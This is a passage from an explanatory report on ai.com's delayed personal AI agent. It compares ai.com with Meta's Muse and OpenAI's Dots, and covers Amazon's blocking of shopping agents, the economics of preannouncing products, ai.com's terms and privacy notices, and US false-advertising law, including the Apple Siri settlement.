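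This is Meta's own description, so it is better evidence of the intended design than of how well the safeguards work. But it gives customers and security researchers specific claims to check, whereas ai.com had promised isolation, encryption and permissions without explaining how they would work together.

The two companies' privacy promises also overlap. ai.com promised each user separate encryption keys, but that leaves open who would hold them. Meta planned a later version, Muse Confidential VM, in which only the user would hold the key and Meta could not read the data. This implies that Meta could have read at least some of users' data at launch.

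SiliconANGLE wrote that Muse might be a "tough sell" because of Meta's reputation and recent legal trouble. The agent needs access to accounts that Facebook and Instagram cannot reach, including email, calendars, finances and health apps. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

On 21 October, six weeks after Muse's release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse had been available in Canada only since 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). The total was more than 30 times the 300,000 sign-ups that Marszalek had reported for ai.com.

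The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because it could promote Muse to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Those apps and Messenger together average 3.64 billion daily users. People could also message Muse inside WhatsApp, which many already had. ai.com had to attract people to an unfamiliar website with one advertisement, and then the site failed.

### What 10 million accounts do not show

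Ortutay (2026) ended *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* by asking whether people would actually use Muse. The number of accounts cannot show this, because it counts someone who opened the app once out of curiosity the same as someone who lets Muse run their calendar.

On the same call, Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. If that share applies to all 10 million accounts, about 2.5 million people used Muse on a typical day, which is a large number for a product six weeks old.

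Daily use is still an ambiguous measure, because it could mean asking Muse for a recipe, which any chatbot could supply, or letting it answer email. Judging Muse as an agent would require figures on how many tasks people gave it, how many it finished correctly and how often somebody had to repair the result. Meta's published figures do not cover any of these.

Purchases are better evidence, because they require the agent to act. Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of the engaged users who had bought something through Muse spent over $200 per purchase on average. He also quoted Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, as saying it had never seen so much activity from another service. People were evidently trusting Muse with real money. But a chief executive talking to investors will pick flattering statistics, and Zuckerberg did not say how many purchases went wrong.

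The account total has some outside support. The market research company Sensor Tower had published a similar estimate earlier that week.

Meta also plans to help pay for Muse by charging businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Zuckerberg expected Muse to eventually earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which he said earn a few hundred dollars per user a year. The illustrative hosting cost of $14.50 a month worked out earlier comes to $174 a year. A free agent could pay for itself if Zuckerberg is right about the income, but he was making a forecast about a product in its second month.

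### Amazon's refusal

On 20 September, 12 days after Meta released its AI assistant Muse, Amazon blocked it from shopping on Amazon.com. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* that Meta refused. People who then tried to shop on Amazon through Muse got an automatic message about unauthorised access.

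Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon's security concern is reasonable, since an agent with access to a customer's account could spend money by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to block agents. Bishop described the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. Amazon can show advertisements and other products to a person browsing for a pushchair, but it loses that chance to sell more if an agent does the shopping.

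The block is a problem for ai.com because its home page promised an agent that could use any application. An agent can request a web page through a browser in its virtual machine, but the website's owner can still refuse to serve it. Shared skills would not help, because even perfect instructions for ordering from Amazon are useless to an agent that Amazon blocks.

A hosted agent may also be easier to block than one running on a home computer. Its requests come from a data centre, and few ordinary shoppers' requests do, while an OpenClaw agent on a home computer uses its owner's internet connection. If a company as large as Meta could not persuade Amazon to allow its agent on the site, ai.com would probably not have succeeded either.

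An agent can still be useful without Amazon. A month after Amazon blocked it, Muse passed 10 million accounts, so people evidently found it worth setting up without the largest online shop. Most dentists would also gladly let an agent book an appointment. Amazon's refusal makes "any application" an unrealistic promise, but it does not explain why ai.com had released nothing by September.

### Agents that only handle money

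The trading platforms Robinhood, Kraken and Bitget introduced AI agents for financial tasks, a much narrower job than ai.com had taken on. A trading platform already holds the customer's account and knows every action an agent could take there. It can write firm limits into its software, such as a maximum order size or a ban on withdrawals. The agent may not need a browser or email access, which leaves strangers fewer ways to send it hostile text.

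A narrow agent can still lose money quickly, but the platform can describe in advance the worst it could do. That is nearly impossible for an agent that can use any application.

These products gave people who had reserved an ai.com handle mainly to trade stocks less reason to keep waiting, but they did not help with email and appointments.

### Crypto.com's own AI products

Crypto.com's releases were also narrow in scope. In March, a month after the Super Bowl, the company released an integration that lets people trade on Crypto.com through OpenClaw. It also offers developers a public trading skill and a kit for building their own agents.

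Like ai.com's planned agent, the integration uses OpenClaw and covers trading. But customers have to install and run the agent themselves, which ai.com had offered to do for them. The integration also doesn't send email, move appointments or update a dating profile.

It does suggest that Crypto.com had engineers who could connect OpenClaw to real accounts within weeks of the advertisement. If the two businesses shared staff, a lack of expertise is a less likely explanation for ai.com's delay. But connecting an existing agent to one trading platform is a far smaller job than running hundreds of thousands of agents securely.

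Crypto.com also cut roughly 12% of its staff and attributed the decision to its integration of AI. This doesn't establish that the company had capable agents of its own to release, since a business can replace work with AI tools bought from other developers. The explanation was also convenient, because cryptocurrency prices had been falling and investors may prefer to hear that a company needs fewer people because of AI than because business is poor. It is unclear whether the cut affected anyone working on ai.com.

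The company's AI management certification has even less to do with the unreleased agent. Such certification covers an organisation's procedures, such as who is responsible for its AI systems and how it assesses their risks, so an auditor could approve those procedures without seeing an ai.com agent. The certificate also belongs to Crypto.com, not to the Mentat Forge companies that provide ai.com.

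### Could ai.com have done the same?

Meta and OpenAI released Muse and Dots despite imperfect safeguards, and millions of people signed up, although at least one major website blocked Muse. These releases are strong evidence that a company could offer a personal agent to the public in 2026, which suggests that ai.com had a feasible idea and failed to carry it out.

A more sympathetic reading is that Meta and OpenAI had advantages that ai.com lacked. Both develop their own models, so they can train one for an agent's work and do not pay another developer's profit margin on every step of a task. Both already had enormous numbers of users and could afford heavy losses. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it took in, and Zuckerberg told investors that Muse would need a lot of computing power in the near term. He hoped to make it more than ten times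 as cost-efficient.

These advantages matter most for a free agent serving millions of people, which is what ai.com advertised. If even OpenAI had to start at $100 a month, a new company relying on other developers' models would have struggled to give every Super Bowl viewer an agent within days.

They matter much less for a small release. OpenClaw had become popular while running on other companies' models, and Forlini lists a startup, Instinct, among the companies offering an assistant similar to Dots. So a company doesn't need to be the size of Meta to release a personal agent. Marszalek also had potential customers in Crypto.com's more than 150 million, although it is uncertain how freely ai.com could have used that connection.

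The sympathetic reading therefore explains why ai.com could not match Muse, but not why it had no publicly known users. ai.com could have copied OpenAI and charged a few thousand people a high price, or copied Meta and launched in one country.

Meta's development time counts slightly in ai.com's favour. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described Muse as "long in development", and Meta has far more engineers and computing power than ai.com. It was not unusual for ai.com's agent to be unfinished in February 2026, after less than a year's work, and even by the summer this could have looked like an ordinary software delay.

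ai.com's agent also became harder to sell after September. Cointelegraph reported the "stealth mode" statement on 30 September, the day after OpenAI released Dots and three weeks after Meta released Muse. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that Muse was rolling out there by 7 December. In February, ai.com could have offered many people their first personal agent, but by December it would have had to persuade them to choose its agent over a free one from Meta, or over a Dot that came with a ChatGPT subscription they might already have.

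## Advertising a product before it is ready

Companies often publicise a product before customers can get it, a practice economists call preannouncement. Carmakers and film studios do it routinely, and few people object as long as the car or film comes out. But an early announcement can benefit a company even when the product is late, so the company may be tempted to announce too soon or to promise a date it will probably miss.

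### Why a company might announce early

An early announcement can stop customers from choosing a rival product before the launch. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) shows this in a theoretical model of products that become more useful as more people use them. In the model, an old technology is on sale, a new and incompatible one is coming, and new customers keep arriving. If they don't know about the new technology, they choose the old one, which may gain so many users that the new one fails. If the new technology's maker announces it early, some customers wait. The old technology then has fewer users on the launch date, and the new one has customers ready to adopt it.

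Farrell and Saloner found that an early announcement can decide which technology wins and leave customers as a whole worse off. Their model fits ai.com's plan in one respect, because agents that share skills would become more useful as the network grew. But someone who reserves a handle can still use ChatGPT or OpenClaw while waiting, which weakens the effect.

How long people are willing to wait depends on when they expect the product. Suppose an existing agent is worth $10 a month to somebody, and the promised one would be worth $20 a month. Switching from one to the other takes $60 worth of effort, since the user has to reconnect accounts and teach the new agent their preferences. Over 12 months, the choices are worth:

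| Choice | New agent arrives after 1 month | New agent arrives after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Use the existing agent all year | $120 | $120 |
| Use the existing agent, then switch | $170 | $100 |
| Wait for the new agent | $220 | $80 |

Waiting is the best choice if the delay is one month but the worst if it is eight. A company that wants people to wait therefore gains from promising an early date, and Marszalek promised a rollout within 48 hours.

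The same promise can keep a customer waiting more than once. Suppose seven months have passed and the customer still expects the agent next month. Over the remaining five months, waiting is worth $80 and the existing agent only $50, so they wait again, even though choosing the existing agent at the start would have been worth more over the whole year. Someone who would never agree to an eight-month wait can end up waiting that long one month at a time. A message about a queue makes this more likely, because people expect queues to move.

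An early announcement can also attract partners. ai.com planned a marketplace for other developers' skills, and developers prefer to write skills for a service they expect to have many users. The 300,000 sign-ups that Marszalek reported would be useful to show them, or investors, even before anyone had an agent.

Giving out handles may also benefit ai.com. Each handle costs the company almost nothing, but only one person can have it. Somebody who has secured @anna has a reason to return at launch, and may not want to start again elsewhere as @anna4827. The company also has that person's email address, so it can send them the launch announcement.

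None of this is evidence of what Marszalek intended. He says he bought the Super Bowl slot before work on the product began, and the date of the game was fixed. A company in that position can easily have its advertisement ready before its product, without any plan to keep customers away from its rivals. If there was such a plan, it seems to have had little effect, since more than 10 million people had set up accounts with Meta's Muse by October.

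### What a missed date costs

A company that misses a date loses some credibility. People who entered a credit card in February and heard nothing for months may ignore the email announcing that their agent is ready, and developers may want to see users before they write skills.

Share prices also tend to fall when companies announce product delays. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that had announced delays to new products. On average, the announcement reduced a company's market value by 5.25% compared with what the wider market's movements would have predicted.

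That figure doesn't transfer directly to ai.com. The sample consisted of publicly traded companies that had publicly admitted to a delay. Companies may not bother to announce minor delays, so the average probably overstates the cost of an ordinary delay. ai.com has no known share price and has never formally announced a delay. A private company can stop talking about its product, so "stealth mode" does it little harm in the short run.

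The damage could still spread to Crypto.com, since a cryptocurrency platform depends on customers believing its chief executive. Marszalek runs both companies and compared them in ai.com's press release.

### What registrants agreed to

If someone has paid nothing, ai.com's *User Terms and Conditions* cap its liability to them at $100, or $50 for beta features. A registrant would still have to prove a loss to receive anything. If all 300,000 reported registrants proved losses of $100 each, ai.com would owe $30 million, less than half the price of its domain. Under the beta limit, it would owe $15 million.

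The ordinary $100 limit does not apply to gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. A registrant who could prove that ai.com knew it had no agent to offer might therefore claim more. The same exceptions may not apply to the $50 limit, because the clause on beta features overrides the section that contains them.

American users also gave up the right to join a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. A user with a claim must take it to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, or to a small claims court. The user pays the fee to start an arbitration, and ai.com pays most of the remaining costs. Each side normally pays its own lawyers. Few people would pursue a claim this way over $100, even with a good case.

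Users have 30 days to opt out of arbitration. The clause first requires a certified letter to the office in Tyler, Texas, then mentions notice by email, so a cautious person would send both. Someone who signed up on the night of the Super Bowl had until about 10 March. By then the agent was a month late, which may have looked like an ordinary delay, and few people read an arbitration clause before they have a dispute.

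The version of the terms for customers outside the United States has no such opt-out. Both versions preserve any consumer rights that a contract cannot remove under the law of a person's home country. The arbitration clause may therefore have little effect in countries with strong consumer protection.

ai.com can add or remove any feature without notice, in addition to its right under the international terms to discontinue the service. Under both versions, users acknowledge that they have not relied on any statement outside the terms. ai.com could cite that clause against somebody who signed up because the press release promised an agent "immediately". A court might give it little weight in a contract that consumers had no chance to negotiate, and it does not bind a regulator.

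Another clause forbids people to use the service for "disparaging" ai.com, and the company decides what counts as disparaging. The clause could discourage early testers from publishing bad reviews, though probably few of them have read it. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 generally voids standard contract terms that prohibit honest reviews.

### The data people handed over

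ai.com collects account information including a name, email address, profile image and login credentials, according to its international *Privacy Notice*. The site also records technical details such as the visitor's IP address, location data and device type. Many people gave it credit card details as well. The notice lists billing details only for people who buy something, so it does not clearly cover a card entered to prove that the user was human.

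ai.com's strongest privacy promises, on isolation and model training, concern the agent's data. But somebody still in the queue has no agent, so these promises protect emails and calendars that ai.com presumably doesn't have yet.

The rules for account information are looser. The *U.S. Privacy Notice* allows ai.com to use account identifiers and general usage patterns for promotional messages. It also discloses that partners such as payment processors and security vendors may collect account data in ways that count as a "sale" under California law, which covers more than selling names for cash. Californians can opt out. The international notice also allows account data to pass to a new owner if the business is sold or reorganised. The list of registrants could still have some value to a buyer even if ai.com never released an agent.

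People who no longer want to wait can ask ai.com to delete their data. It promises to erase a closed account's infrastructure and "associated data", but it is unclear whether that includes the name and email address, so it would be sensible to ask explicitly for those to be deleted.

### The US test for deceptive advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, defined deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

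The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, applied two principles in *Apple Intelligence* (2025): a company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, and the reviewer judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, including its pictures. The Division also accepts that companies may advertise products before launch if they can support their claims at that time.

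By this test, the Super Bowl advertisement is probably the safest part of ai.com's campaign. It told viewers to get a handle, which they could do once the site recovered, and its prediction that "AGI is coming" is too vague to test.

The press release is harder to defend. Its words "can now generate" and "immediately" would lead a reasonable reader to expect an agent within minutes, but people who signed up joined a queue. The claim is also material, because getting an agent was the main reason to sign up.

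ai.com's best reply is that it offered an early version of a free service. It promised tasks such as trading stocks only "soon", and its site carried a "BETA" label, at least by October. Demand was also unusually high on the night of the game. If ai.com had created agents for some people and reasonably expected to create the rest within days, its claims would have been optimistic, and events would have proved them wrong.

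This reply is a better defense of the claims about the agent's abilities than of the claim that it was available. "Soon" referred to what users would do with their agents, whereas "now" and "immediately" referred to getting one. A beta label warns people to expect faults, but it also implies that there is a product to try. Heavy traffic is a poor excuse for a delay of several months, unless the company can produce records showing that people in the queue were being given access.

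Those records would also largely show whether the queue message was deceptive. If ai.com had no agent to give out, the message could mislead people about the reason for the delay. The message could also be material, because people who believe they are in a moving queue are less likely to delete their card details or look for another agent.

Free sign-up matters more in a private lawsuit than in an FTC case. The FTC treats consumers as harmed if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and some people presumably would not have given their card details. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law it administers, so consumers have to rely on other laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law, which let private individuals sue only if they have lost money or property. Reserving a username and waiting a few months would be a weak basis for claiming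 such a loss.

### Apple's delayed Siri

The closest recent comparison is Apple's advertising of Siri, its voice assistant. In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a new version of Siri. It would understand what was on the screen, use personal information on the phone and take actions across apps, much as ai.com's agent was supposed to do. Apple promoted these abilities alongside the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September without any of the Apple Intelligence features. The first features arrived in late October and others followed over the next five months, but in March 2025 Apple delayed the new Siri abilities.

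Apple had meanwhile advertised Apple Intelligence on its website as "Available Now", above descriptions of features that customers could not yet use. The National Advertising Division opened an inquiry on its own initiative. Apple pointed to a footnote explaining that some features would arrive in later updates, and to press releases about what had already launched. The division found that these disclosures were too hard to notice, were too far from the claim, and contradicted the main message. A longer note describing Apple Intelligence as "available in beta" did not make the claim acceptable either, which suggests that ai.com's small beta label may not be enough.

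In April 2025, the division recommended that Apple avoid implying that unavailable features were available. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations, and it permanently withdrew a commercial that showed the new Siri. Under each delayed Siri feature, it also added a bold notice that the feature was still in development, and the division accepted the wording. ai.com could have added a similar notice to its home page at almost no cost.

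The National Advertising Division cannot fine anyone, and companies follow its decisions voluntarily. The lawsuits cost Apple more. On 19 March 2025, an iPhone buyer named Peter Landsheft sued the company in California, and the court later combined his case with seven similar ones. The buyers' claims included false advertising, fraud and breach of contract, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). They argued that they had paid too much for phones that lacked the advertised features.

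Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that a delay of only two Siri features could not support such sweeping claims, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025). Apple pointed out that it had announced a gradual rollout, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that any loss disappears once the missing feature arrives. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) called this a potentially powerful defence that no court had tested in the case.

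The argument's weakness is that a customer who buys a phone for a feature that arrives two years later has gone two years without it, and may have replaced the phone by then. But if courts accepted the argument, companies would risk less by advertising unfinished products, as long as they eventually finished them.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The buyers' lawyers had estimated from a consumer survey that the promised Siri features added 5.5% to what people paid. At an average price of about $1,110, that is roughly $61 per phone, or $2.26 billion for 37 million phones. The settlement is about 11% of that total.

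The court gave preliminary approval in July. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reported on 7 December that buyers had until 21 December to file a claim, and that a final approval hearing was set for 24 February 2027. The baseline payment is $25 per phone, but it could rise to $95 if few people file. The buyers' lawyers expected claimants to receive at least $61.06, which their experts believe is the full amount people overpaid. That is possible despite the 11% figure because most buyers never file a claim.

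Apple's shareholders have sued separately, alleging that the company also overstated Siri's abilities to investors. Apple moved to dismiss that case on 25 February 2026, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors.

ai.com's conduct looks worse than Apple's in one way. Apple had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features by the time it settled, and its customers had a working phone throughout. No member of the public is known to have received an ai.com agent.

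But ai.com faces much less legal risk, because Apple sold devices and ai.com gave away usernames. Apple's buyers could calculate their loss as a share of the purchase price, which for a free username is zero. They could also sue as a group, which made a $61 loss worth a lawyer's time, whereas ai.com's terms require nearly every American registrant to bring a claim alone. The shareholder case has no obvious counterpart, since ai.com has no publicly traded shares.

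### Whether anyone has acted against ai.com

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, FTC action or National Advertising Division decision over ai.com's advertising has come to light.

This is only weak evidence that regulators have no concerns. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential until it files a case or reaches a settlement. ai.com's US terms also make arbitration confidential, so a few registrants could have brought claims without anybody else hearing about them.

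The FTC has brought or resolved more than a dozen cases over exaggerated claims about AI since late 2024, by Loeb & Loeb's count. The most relevant is against Air AI, which had advertised its software as able to replace human customer service staff. The company settled in March 2026 with an $18 million judgment. It may have been the first US consumer protection case about AI agents.

However, Air AI's customers had allegedly lost as much as $250,000, while ai.com's registrants are not known to have lost anything comparable. A regulator with limited staff would reasonably pursue a case like Air AI's first. ai.com would become a more likely target if it started charging the cards it had collected and the agent still didn't work as advertised.
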